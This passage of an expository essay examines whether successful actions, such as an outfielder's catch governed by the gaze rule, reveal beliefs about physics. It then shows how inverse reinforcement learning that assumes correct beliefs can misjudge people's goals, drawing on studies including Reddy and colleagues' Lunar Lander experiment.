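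The display may also have helped. Before the experiment, the researchers tested what rhythm people expected of a pendulum on such a screen, then set the swing to match a pendulum about six metres away. The students could watch it swing under gravity before they had to act. Players of the spring game, by contrast, could not have guessed from a picture how the springs would behave. A natural display is unlikely to be enough, though, because students in the study by Vicovaro and colleagues timed even a life-size falling sphere poorly.

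The pendulum students also received feedback, whereas Krist's children did not when they dropped the ball. But the pendulum students hardly improved with practice, so if feedback explains the different results, most of its effect must have come almost immediately. The spring game shows, too, that people do not always learn the right rule from practice with full feedback.

The standard for a Newtonian result also differed. In the pendulum test, the calibrated physics model only had to fit better than several wrong rules, whereas the puck experiments tested whether effort grew in the right proportion to distance. A student could pass the pendulum test while expecting every ball to fall somewhat too quickly, but a person who pressed slightly too long for distant pucks would look less Newtonian.

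The need to learn the control probably best explains the results of the sliding tasks, but the clicks of Zago's participants seem to need another explanation, such as the difference between judging a time and judging a place. A direct test would give the same people the same falling ball and change only the response. They could move a bucket to where the ball will land, press a key when it lands, or hold down a key to set its launch speed. If the best-fitting rule changed with the response while the scene and feedback stayed the same, the number of different beliefs researchers infer from people's actions would depend partly on how many ways they gave people to act.

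## Whether a successful action shows a belief about dynamics

When the walking woman lets go of the ball early, she acts as if it will travel forward. She may not believe that it will, even if her actions always succeed, because people can reach a moving object without any expectation of where it is going. In the best-studied example, a baseball outfielder can run to meet a high ball just by watching it, without knowing where it will land.

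### Reaching a ball without predicting where it will land

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out what a fielder sees when a ball comes straight towards him. Suppose the ball starts at eye height with forward speed $v_x$ and upward speed $v_y$, and ignore the air. After a time $t$ its height above eye level is

$$y = v_y t - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}gt(T - t)$$

where $T = 2v_y/g$ is the length of the whole flight. A fielder standing at the landing point is then a horizontal distance $v_x(T - t)$ from the ball. The tangent of the gaze angle $\alpha$, the angle at which the fielder looks up, is the height divided by this distance:

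$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T - t)}{v_x(T - t)} = \frac{gt}{2v_x}$$

The remaining flight time cancels out, so the tangent of the gaze angle rises at a steady rate. For a ball that travels forward at 15 metres a second and stays up for four seconds, the angle is 18 degrees after one second, 33 after two, 44 after three and 53 at the end. The fielder's gaze keeps rising even though the ball is falling for the last two seconds.

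The tangent does not rise steadily for a fielder in the wrong place. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains that if the fielder sees the rise slow down, the ball will land in front of them, and if they see it speed up, the ball will fly over them. The fielder can therefore run forward in the first case and back in the second.

To see that this works, suppose the fielder runs so that $\tan\alpha = ct$, for any constant $c$. The distance to the ball is its height divided by the tangent:

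$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T - t)}{ct} = \frac{g(T - t)}{2c}$$

This shrinks to zero exactly when $t = T$, so the fielder meets the ball as it comes down to eye level. The fielder does not need to know the ball's speed, the length of its flight or the strength of gravity. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation, referred to here as "the gaze rule". *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* emphasises that a fielder who uses it does not need to predict where the ball will be.

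Chapman wrongly thought that air resistance on the ball was negligible. Even so, *Paradoxical popups* (2008) reports that many studies have found fielders using this kind of strategy, and that dogs catching Frisbees seem to use it too. The evidence is strongest for balls hit straight at the fielder. Researchers still disagree about how fielders control their sideways running when the ball is hit to one side.

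Not everyone accepts that fielders catch a ball without predicting where it will land. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* describes the view of Chodosh and colleagues that a good fielder looks at the ball, works out where it will land, runs there at full speed and waits. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) dispute this in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, citing films in which fielders reach the landing point at the same time as the ball. They acknowledge that a fielder may finish moving sideways early and appear to wait. But arriving just in time doesn't rule out prediction, since a fielder who knew the landing point might see no reason to hurry.

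### What catchers say they do

Skilled catchers may use the gaze rule without being able to describe it. Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games how they would know whether to move forwards or backwards for a ball thrown from 20 metres away. Only one mentioned the changing angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who was working the problem out on the spot, and he got the use of the angle wrong. The others either said they knew from experience or said they would look at where the ball reached its highest point. Fielders cannot be relying on the highest point, because they start running in the right direction before the ball reaches it.

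In a second experiment, the researchers explained the gaze angle to 24 students and asked how it would change for five kinds of throw. The students were up to 98% accurate for the other throws, but only 28% accurate for a ball caught in front of the eyes, which is the catch a fielder tries to make. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident in this answer as in their correct ones, and the better players were no more accurate.

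Nine more students then caught balls thrown from eight metres away while attending to their gaze, and immediately afterwards picked the best of seven descriptions of how it had moved. For the catch closest to eye level, only one student correctly chose "up at a decreasing rate". Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

The change they missed was sizeable. By the formula above, a ball that covers eight metres in one second makes the gaze rise at about 35 degrees a second at the start and still at about 26 at the end. The students could not have been steering by the descriptions they chose.

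These answers show ignorance about the catcher's own gaze, however, rather than a false view of how balls fly. A student who misdescribes the gaze angle may still have accurate ideas about where the ball will land. Shaffer and McBeath (2005), in *Naive beliefs in baseball*, come closer to a disagreement about dynamics. They found that people, whatever their experience of baseball, think a fly ball reaches its highest point much later than it does. People's estimates matched the moment when they were looking most steeply upward. In the four-second example, the ball is highest after two seconds, but the fielder is looking most steeply upward at the end.

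The two studies found roughly opposite confusions. Reed's students described their gaze as if they had watched the ball from the side, where it goes up and comes down. Shaffer and McBeath's observers described the ball's path as if it followed their gaze. Neither error need affect a catch, because a person using the gaze rule responds to the changing angle itself, whatever they believe about it.

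### A planner can follow the same rule

Fielders may have an action-implied belief about the ball's flight even if they seem to rely only on a visual trick, as Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) show in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*. They programmed a simulated fielder with an internal model of the ball's flight, a limited field of view, imprecise vision and a delay in reacting. At every moment the fielder planned the movements that would best balance getting to the ball, reducing uncertainty about it and saving energy.

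This fielder followed the gaze rule even though nobody had given it the rule. Earlier researchers had tested people on a case where the ball flies 15 metres in three seconds and the fielder starts about six metres from the landing point. In that case, the tangent of this fielder's gaze angle rose at an almost perfectly constant rate. The fielder also followed three related rules that researchers had proposed for sideways movement.

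The planner broke the rules when the ball was going over its head and it couldn't run backwards fast enough. It then turned away, sprinted, and looked for the ball again as it got close. It checked the ball less often when its predictions were more reliable and when its reactions took longer compared with the flight. Outfielders reportedly turn their backs on the ball in this way too, and the gaze rule cannot guide them while they do.

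The simulation shows that following the gaze rule is compatible with having a model of the ball's flight. It can't show that people have such a model, because the researchers built one in. Reed and colleagues describe a computer experiment by McLeod and Maass in which a simulated fielder learned to follow the rule without being given a model. A small artificial neural network received only the changing gaze angle and produced a forward or backward acceleration. McLeod and Maass varied the network at random and kept the versions that got closest to the ball. After about 50 rounds, it too was running so that its gaze rose at a decreasing rate. Both simulated fielders behaved as people do on an ordinary fly ball, though only the first was given a physical model.

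There may be no sharp line between predicting where a target will be and reacting to where it is. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best way to pursue a target under different assumptions about what the pursuer gains. The solutions range from heading straight for the target's predicted location to moving towards its current one, with mixtures in between.

### Four ways to tell prediction from a rule or a habit

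A successful action could come from prediction, the gaze rule, or a practised habit, such as letting go of a ball one step before a mark. Ordinary catches do not distinguish between these explanations, so an observer has to change the conditions. The table shows the behaviour expected under each explanation.

| Change | Gaze rule | Practised habit | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hide the path** | Guidance stops when the ball disappears | Works for familiar launches | Works, with errors that grow the longer the ball is hidden |
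| **Change gravity** | Still works while the ball is visible | Errs as if gravity were normal | Errs as if gravity were normal, until the person learns otherwise |
| **Change the goal** | Helps only if the new goal also depends on how the ball looks | No help | Helps with any goal that depends on where or when the ball lands |
| **Use a new action** | Works for other ways of moving oneself | Little or no help | Works once the person knows what the new action does |

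None of these tests is decisive alone. People relying on a habit and people relying on a model make the same errors when gravity first changes. They differ only later, when they have learned the new gravity from one set of throws and meet a different set. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may use the same steady rise as a warning that something is about to hit them, so dodging the ball would be a poor choice of new goal. Someone with a good model may also fail at a new action because the control is unfamiliar, as players did when they launched pucks with a strange spring.

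### The fielder and the hidden ball

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, varied gravity for fielders in virtual reality. The analysis included eleven people. A football flew towards them from 40 metres away and landed three metres from where they stood, under normal gravity or gravity 10% weaker or stronger. The ball vanished after 90% of its flight, and participants received no feedback on their performance.

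The researchers proposed that fielders combine what they see with assumptions about gravity and the size of the ball. At the start of the flight, the time until the ball returns to eye level is

$$T = \frac{2s\dot\alpha}{g\theta}$$

where $s$ is the ball's real diameter, $\theta$ is the angle it takes up in the fielder's view and $\dot\alpha$ is how fast the gaze angle is rising. The size gives the distance, the distance and the gaze give the upward speed, and gravity gives the time. Someone who assumed normal gravity when it was really 10% stronger would overestimate this time by 10%.

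The gaze rule does not depend on gravity. With the landing point and flight time fixed, stronger gravity multiplies the ball's height, and so the tangent, by the same factor throughout the flight. The tangent still rises steadily, so a fielder who followed the rule perfectly would take the same path whatever the gravity. The real fielders' paths changed with gravity. A simulated fielder that followed the rule with imperfect control could also respond to gravity, but the researchers found that its paths didn't change the way the real fielders' did, even after they gave it extra adjustable numbers. Their predictive fielder matched the real paths better.

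However, the fielders relied only weakly on normal gravity. In the best fit to their running, normal gravity had a weight of only about 0.19, and the simulated value had the rest. With that weighting, they would overestimate the flight time by about 2% in 10% stronger gravity. A weight of about a half better fitted their final timing judgment, which they made after the ball had vanished. The evidence comes from a small group making short runs without feedback, so the gaze rule may still have a larger role in real games. Aguado and López-Moliner acknowledge that the two accounts are nearly indistinguishable at normal gravity.

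How fielders judge whether they can reach a ball is another hint that they use more than the gaze rule. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded that fielders do not use the rule to make this judgment. A fielder who can tell early that a ball is out of reach has some other information, which may or may not be a predicted landing point.

Tests that hide the ball give clearer results. In *Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti, 2012), 24 people watched a baseball scene from the side, moved a fielder with a mouse and clicked when the ball should reach his hand. Partway down, the ball sometimes began to move as if gravity had vanished or doubled. It stayed visible in one session, but in the other it disappeared for roughly the last second, after half a second of the altered motion. The table gives the average click timing for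 the 12 people in the first of the experiment's two versions.

| Gravity late in the flight | Ball visible | Ball hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 ms early | 383 ms early |
| Normal | 25 ms early | 118 ms early |
| Double | 22 ms early | 65 ms late |

Gravity made little difference when people could see the ball, as we would expect if they kept correcting themselves by watching it. When the ball was hidden, they clicked much too early for the weightless ball and late for the heavy one, as if they expected both to fall under normal gravity.

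Experience had an effect that the averages don't show. People who did the hidden session first timed normal falls about correctly. Those who had watched the altered falls in full a month earlier clicked early for normal falls and about on time for double gravity. They seem to have come to expect a faster fall. But no single new value of gravity explains their clicks, because it should also have made them click earlier than the other group for the weightless ball, and they didn't.

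The pendulum student is a clearer case. The gaze rule can't explain where the student put the bucket, because the ball was out of sight for the whole fall. A habit of putting the bucket in one place can't explain it either, since the right position changed with the moment of the cut and the height of the bucket. The students had to release the ball as well as catch it, which tested transfer, and the same physics fitted both tasks. But nobody changed gravity or gave the students a goal other than getting the ball into the bucket.

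Years of seeing things swing and fall may have given the students a large memorised table of where objects land. But a table that covers new combinations of speed and height, and serves two different actions, would do most of what an internal model does. Whether an observer calls the students' ability a habit matters less as they pass more tests of this kind.

### What philosophers would count as a belief

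In *Inquiry* (1984), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, in a world where it and one's other beliefs were true. Running to the landing point satisfies only one of the fielder's possible desires. If he believed that the ball would land there, the same belief should also lead him to warn a child standing on the spot, or to bet on it. The gaze rule would support neither action. Stalnaker's account therefore already includes something like the change of goal, and success in one kind of action is not enough to show a belief.

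Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) includes the principle that a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence, after reflection, believes what the sentence expresses. By this standard, the walking woman believes that the ball will fall straight down, whatever her hand does, and Reed's students believe that their gaze went up and then stayed constant. The principle fits what people maintain on reflection, but it doesn't explain why their actions succeed. Kripke also considers a stronger version, in which a speaker who isn't reticent believes only what he is disposed to assent to. On that version, the woman would have no belief that the ball will travel forward. It also doesn't apply to a dog, because it covers only speakers.

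Schwitzgebel denies that such cases require a yes-or-no answer. He treats a belief, like courage, as a pattern of dispositions to act, speak, think and feel, and someone who has only part of the pattern is in between believing and not believing. His examples include a driver who has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed but keeps heading for it. The woman would be in between as well. This describes her accurately and directs attention to which dispositions she has, but it isn't enough on its own to predict what she will do with the next ball.

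Tamar Gendler calls the automatic part of such cases "alief". In *Alief and Belief* (2008), she describes people on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon who tremble even though they believe the walkway is safe. In a state of alief, something in the surroundings automatically triggers a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, which are linked by association. Unlike a belief, which is supposed to change with the evidence as a whole, an alief can persist in someone who knows better.

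The drift in reaching for a target with a rotated cursor looks rather like an alief, since it continued even though people had correct instructions. The gaze rule fits less well, because a fielder's running responds at once to new visual evidence about the ball, though not to verbal evidence.

Reed and colleagues suggest another dividing line, based on whether a person can combine a piece of knowledge with other things they know. They think the brain holds the gaze rule in the strengths of its neural connections, in a form people can't put into words or use in other reasoning. They still call this knowledge. By contrast, someone who believes that the ball will land in a puddle can conclude that it will get wet.

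The Los Angeles Times' *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995) reports that, according to the psychologists Mary Kaiser and Michael McBeath, fielders run into walls because they follow a simple rule instead of computing where the ball is heading. A fielder who knew that the ball would land beyond the wall could have combined that with the wall's location and stopped. The example is only suggestive, because a fielder who had predicted the landing point correctly might still not notice the wall, or might think the catch was worth getting hurt.

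*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues, against the prevailing view, that a person cannot be skilled at an activity without knowing facts about it. Even if that is right, a fielder might not need to know where the ball will land, only that one should keep one's eye on it.

### A working definition for an observer

An observer can try to predict what someone will do without deciding which of these philosophers is right. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) distinguish two problems. The person who is moving has to estimate the state of the world from imprecise senses, and the experimenter has to infer those estimates from the movement. In their examples, they take the dynamics as given and infer what the person tries to avoid, but they note that the same method could in principle infer other parts of the model.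 For the experimenter's problem, a belief matters only through its effect on behaviour.

The action-implied belief can then be defined relative to a stated class of tasks. It consists of the dynamics that, together with the person's known goals, correctly predict what the person does across that class. With the choice rule given earlier for preference learners, one can write this as

$$\hat{T}_K = \arg\max_T \sum_{k \in K} \log P(a_k \mid s_k; R_k, T)$$

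Here $K$ is the class of tasks, and $s_k$, $a_k$ and $R_k$ are the situation, the action and the known reward in task $k$. The formula selects the dynamics $T$ that make the observed actions most probable. Some candidate will always fit best, even if all of them are bad, so the observer should fit the dynamics on some of the tasks and check whether they predict behaviour in the rest.

Stating the class means stating what the person can see, what they are trying to do, how they respond and which physical conditions vary. The gaze rule shows why this is necessary. If a fielder follows the rule perfectly and can see the ball, and gravity differs from one throw to the next, the dynamics that best predict the fielder's running are the true ones for each throw, as if the fielder knew the strength of gravity every time. This would be an absurd description of the fielder's mind, but it is a correct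 prediction for that class. The prediction would fail as soon as the ball went out of sight, but an observer who had stated the class would not have claimed that it covered that case.

A class of responses can also be too wide. If punches and clicks imply different dynamics, the observer has to either settle for two narrower classes or find out which difference between the responses explains the disagreement.

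We have only seen the walking woman release a ball about 60 centimetres early, at one pace and from one height. A belief in the correct dynamics would explain this, but so would a habit of letting go one step before the mark. If she ran at three metres a second, she would have to let go about 1.35 metres early to hit the mark. If she still let go 60 centimetres early, the ball would land 75 centimetres past it, and a belief in the correct dynamics would not explain her running release.

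## How a wrong account of beliefs becomes a wrong account of goals

So far, the observer has known which mark the walking woman is aiming for. Now suppose there are two marks, and the observer has to work out from a single release which one she is aiming for. She walks at 1.4 metres a second and drops the ball from 0.9 metres above the floor. It falls for 0.43 seconds and lands 60 centimetres ahead of the point of release. The near mark is directly below the point of release, and the far mark is where the ball lands.

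She may want to hit the far mark and expect the ball to travel forward, or she may want to hit the near mark and expect the ball to fall straight down, in which case she has missed by 60 centimetres. The other two combinations of goal and belief are much less likely, because they would have led her to let go somewhere else.

| What she wants | What she expects | Where she would mean to let go |
|---|---|---|
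| Far mark | Ball travels forward | Where she did |
| Near mark | Ball falls straight down | Where she did |
| Far mark | Ball falls straight down | 60 cm later |
| Near mark | Ball travels forward | 60 cm earlier |

Suppose that her releases scatter around the intended point with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. If the errors follow a normal curve, a release 60 centimetres from the intended point is only $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, times as likely as one exactly on it. Let $q$ be the probability that the straight-down belief guides her hand, as the observer sees it before she lets go. If the observer also thinks that she is equally likely to want either mark, Bayes' rule gives

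$$P(\text{far} \mid \text{release}) = \frac{(1-q) + q\,e^{-8}}{1 + e^{-8}} \approx 1 - q$$

An observer's confidence that she wants the far mark should therefore equal the observer's confidence that she acts on the right physics, whether that is 90% or 30%. The release alone is no evidence about her goal. It only lets the observer infer her goal from an assumption about her belief.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act on the real dynamics, which amounts to setting $q$ to zero, so it would assign the far mark a probability above 99.9%. It would be wrong about anyone who lets go directly above the target, as many people did when researchers asked them to drop a ball while walking. Neither more releases at the same pace nor a steadier hand would correct the mistake.

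The mistake would show if the woman stood still, because under either belief she would then drop the ball from directly above the mark she wants. An observer who had wrongly concluded that she wants the far mark would expect her to stand over it, but she would stand over the near one. If the observer had meanwhile built a machine to drop the ball for her, using accurate physics, it would hit the far mark every time, which she doesn't want.

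### Why more observation is not enough

Asking her to stand still works because the observer has already assumed that she wants one of two marks, holds one of two beliefs and is trying to succeed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could conclude without such assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, which specifies an action for every situation. It includes everything that comes between wanting and acting, such as false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The task is to find a planner and a reward that together produce the policy:

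$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can be defined to return that policy whatever the reward is. Unless we limit the planner, the woman's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help, because some very simple explanations fit any behaviour. One is that the woman wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she then does. These explanations require little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic one also has to describe her goals and the particular ways she falls short of them. Every realistic explanation also has a counterpart that is about as simple, in which the woman wants the opposite, such as to miss the mark, and consistently chooses what is worst for her.

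The argument measures something's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result fails in some contrived languages, and they present their central claims about simplicity as semi-formal. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning, which observation cannot supply. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

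Few people would take the mirror-image woman seriously, and a modest assumption that people are not perfectly self-defeating would exclude her. That assumption would not help with the two marks, because a sensible observer could accept either explanation of the release. To choose between them, the observer needs a much more specific assumption about how the woman releasing the ball expects it to fall.

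Economists reach a similar conclusion by counting. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. In a world with $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions, behaviour provides $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. By their count, the rewards, beliefs and patience behind that behaviour involve

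$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

A board of 49 squares with four possible moves gives 147 known numbers and 9,752 unknown ones. Of the unknowns, 9,604 describe beliefs about where each move leads.

Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that some methods make it without stating it. Model-free methods learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next. They never specify what people expected, so the actual outcomes stand in for people's expectations. Using such a method means assuming that the woman expected her ball to land where it did.

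The assumption also matters outside the laboratory. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. If such a method assumes drivers know how long each road takes, a driver who wrongly believes a bridge is slow will look like one who dislikes bridges.

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. This assumption, along with some limits on the form the beliefs could take, let them infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They attributed the servers' departures from the best strategy to distorted beliefs.

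Betting does not fully avoid the problem. Tsakas (2023) notes in *Belief identification by proxy* that ordinary choices cannot reveal beliefs unless we assume that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. If the walking woman values a prize more when she hits her mark, her bet on the landing place reflects both what she expects and what she hopes for. Tsakas proposes adding a proxy, another event in which the person has no stake once the original outcome is fixed. The person's beliefs about the proxy under each possible outcome are then enough to work out their belief about the original outcome.

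### Inferring the beliefs first

Reddy and colleagues make the same trade as the tennis researchers, but only as a first step towards inferring an unknown goal.

In the choice rule given earlier, the value $Q$ of an action depends on the reward and on the believed dynamics $T$ through a pair of equations:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

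An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the situation $s'$ that the person expects to reach, with $\gamma$ reducing the weight of later rewards. $V$ is a softened maximum over the values of the available actions, so for two actions worth 5 and 1, $V$ is 5.02. Beliefs affect behaviour through the first equation, called the soft Bellman equation, because the person averages over the outcomes that $T$ predicts, whether or not they would really occur.

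A program normally learns dynamics from records of situations, actions and results. That would recover the real dynamics, since an outcome that a person wrongly expected never appears in the records. Reddy and colleagues use only the situations and actions, and search for the $T$ under which the actions make sense. They do this by minimising

$$-\sum \log P(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum \delta(s,a)^2$$

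The first sum is small when the $Q$ values make the person's actions probable. The second is small when the $Q$ values follow from the known reward and the proposed $T$, because $\delta$ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. Without the second sum, the program could pick any $Q$ values that reproduced the actions, and $T$ would make no difference. The number $\rho$ sets the balance between the two sums. Each training task has its own $Q$ values because the rewards differ, but all the tasks share one $T$.

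Sharing $T$ among several tasks is one of the two safeguards against absurd beliefs mentioned earlier. The other limits people to outcomes that some available action could really produce. In effect, the program assumes that someone who takes action $a$ expects the real result of some action $b$, which may be a different one:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,b)\, f(b \mid s,a)$$

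Here $f$ is the probability that a person who takes action $a$ has the effect of $b$ in mind. This works for a player who has mixed up the buttons on a controller, but not for the walking woman if she can only hold the ball or let it go. Neither action makes a ball fall straight down from a moving hand, so the safeguard would exclude the belief that the observer needs to consider.

In the second stage, the program applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to a new task, but models the person as acting on the learned $T$. Suppose a player who believes that the left key moves a marker down keeps pressing it, and the marker runs into the left wall. A program that assumed the real dynamics would infer that the player wanted to be on the left, but one that used $T$ would infer that the player was trying to reach the bottom. It could then plan a route to the bottom using the keys that really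 lead there.

### Simulated users and real players

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they had set and could therefore check against the results. In one test, a user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with keys that did not do what the user thought. The method recovered the user's beliefs more accurately with more training tasks. Recovering them was much easier when the user confused the keys in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square.

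In another test, a simulated user with a false belief about motion moved a point across a square with four arrow keys. Each press changed the point's speed, and the point kept moving. The user believed that each press moved the point and that it then stopped, so the user kept overshooting the target or leaving the square. The program correctly inferred that the user believed in a world without inertia. Elementary school children showed a similar belief when they steered a simulated object with pushes.

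The researchers tested reward inference on the same board, with the keys that the user had confused. They measured how well a plan made for the inferred goal would serve the user's real goal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew what the keys did, failed to find the right rewards. The same procedure succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. A third method tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time, and did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

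These results show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The simulated users chose their actions by roughly the rule that the program assumed, and a false belief was their only source of systematic error. Real people may make mistakes for other reasons.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between people. To infer what players believed, the researchers generated 100 random versions of the game's physics, which differed in seven settings such as engine power and game speed, and looked for the mixture of versions that best explained the players' actions. Speed mattered far more than the other settings,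 and the players' actions best fit a game that ran more slowly than the real one.

When a player fired an engine, the program used this slower game to work out where the player expected the lander to go, then took whatever action came closest to producing that movement in the real game. This didn't require information about where the player wanted to land. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

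But this experiment tested assistance, not reward inference. Reddy and colleagues never used the slower game to infer an unknown goal from a real person's actions, so their evidence that learned beliefs lead to better accounts of goals comes entirely from simulated users. A reviewer of their paper suggested filling part of this gap by giving players a slightly different objective, such as hovering.

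### Slow game or slow players

The players acted as if the game ran slowly, but they may not have believed that it did. The researchers did not ask them to predict where the lander would go. The closest item on the questionnaire was "I intuitively understood the physics of the game", which measured how confident the players were rather than what they expected. The average response without help was 4.58, where 4 is neutral.

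Slow reactions could produce much the same behaviour as a mistaken belief about speed. Suppose a simplified lander falls at a steady 20 units a second, and a player sees it at a height of 70 and plans to fire the engine at 50, one second later. A player who knows the speed but presses a quarter of a second late fires at 45. A player who presses without delay but thinks the lander falls at 16 units a second also fires at 45, because they expect the 20-unit fall to take 1.25 seconds.

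The two players would behave differently over a longer fall. If both planned from a height of 110, the late player would still fire at 45, but the one with the wrong belief would now fire at 35. A delay lowers the firing height by the same amount every time, while the effect of an error about speed grows with the length of the fall. Data from real play might therefore distinguish the two players, but only if the method allowed for both delays and wrong beliefs. The method of Reddy and colleagues has no term for a reaction delay, so it can only interpret a consistent delay as noise or as a belief in strange physics.

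Reddy and colleagues argue that the success of the help gives them confidence in the beliefs they inferred. That success is good evidence that the slower game was useful. But help based on that game also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is easier to fly for anyone who can't keep up, whatever they believe. The study compared this help with no help, not with a version that only slowed the lander by the same amount.

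The agreement between players doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers trained each player's program on earlier players' rounds, then found that the player's own rounds led to the same inferred physics. The players might agree because they share a mistaken belief about a new game, but they could also agree because they all have limited reaction times.

A reviewer raised a related objection to the tests on the board, asking whether users who knew how the keys worked might make mistakes solely because they had to choose in real time. That objection does not apply to the simulated users, whose beliefs the researchers had made false on purpose, but it does apply to the people who played Lunar Lander.

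In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may instead know the real dynamics but find them too demanding to plan with, so they plan with a simpler version. A player could then say correctly where the lander was heading and still steer as if it were moving more slowly. The slower game would still be that player's action-implied belief, but it would not reliably predict what the player would say, and explaining the game's physics to the player would not improve the landings.

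The paper's case for expecting false beliefs has a similar weakness. It cites the 1981 pendulum study as evidence that people ignore or underestimate inertia, but the students in that study only drew paths. When Smith and colleagues had students both draw the path and catch the ball, most of those who drew the wrong path caught the ball as if they knew the right one. Reddy and colleagues also hope that the method could reveal young children's theories of physics without asking the children anything. It might reveal the physics that children act on, but this may differ from the theory they would express.

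Errors about goals can also turn into errors about beliefs. To infer the slower game, the researchers had to assume that players wanted what the game rewarded, which included descending gently. If some players enjoyed coming down fast, the researchers would have mistaken that preference for a belief that the lander was moving slowly. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because players had learned the rules and had an obvious target. Researchers studying people who set their own goals would have no such rules or target to rely on.

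### Other ways to go wrong

More recent methods model some of these other causes of error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, a number that changes with the situation. They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method predicted the next action correctly 64.7% of the time on the road and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard one.

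People who look only a short way ahead can make the same mistakes as people with wrong beliefs. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may not have thought far enough ahead to see it arrive, or may have expected it to arrive later. Kim and colleagues model how far ahead people plan but not their wrong beliefs, while Reddy and colleagues model wrong beliefs but not limited planning. A better prediction therefore shows that a method has captured something about the person, but not that it has found the right cause. Kim and colleagues found that planning depth was related to self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, but those reports were about personality, not what people thought the cars would do.

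*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* describes a method that estimates several causes of a person's behavior together. From the way a person follows a target on a screen, it estimates how uncertain their perception of the target and cursor is, how averse they are to effort, and how variable their movements are. It can also estimate how their internal model differs from the target's real motion. This kind of analysis would suit the Lunar Lander data better than one that treats a false belief as the only systematic source of error.

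Beliefs may also change while the observer is watching. Reddy and colleagues assume they stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised but is still struggling. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of fixed behaviour and prove what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning which actions work best. They model an improving estimate of how good each action is, not a belief about physics as such.

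In one version, they assume only that the person's average loss, compared with the best available choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by assuming that the person's latest action in each situation is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options, because someone who has settled on a favourite may reveal very little about how the rest compare. In the other version, people follow a choice rule like the one used above, and their estimates of value converge on the true values. The observer can then count how often the person chooses each option and use those counts to recover the values of all the options, with an error that becomes small on average.

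Both guarantees require mistakes to fade. If the walking woman wants to hit the near mark and keeps letting go directly above it, her losses grow with every drop, and neither guarantee applies to her. The children in Krist's study received no feedback that could have corrected them, and some players in the spring game kept following the wrong rule even after practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show what an observer can learn from people who will eventually get things right, but many of the misconceptions described earlier last a long time.

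The observer's own physics may be wrong as well. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a program that learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of recorded sequences of events. The program can't see everything that happened, so it fills in the hidden part with a model that is slightly off. Its errors about the hidden part distort its comparison of the two sequences, and so distort the reward it infers. Under certain conditions, the average error about the hidden part after $t$ steps is at most

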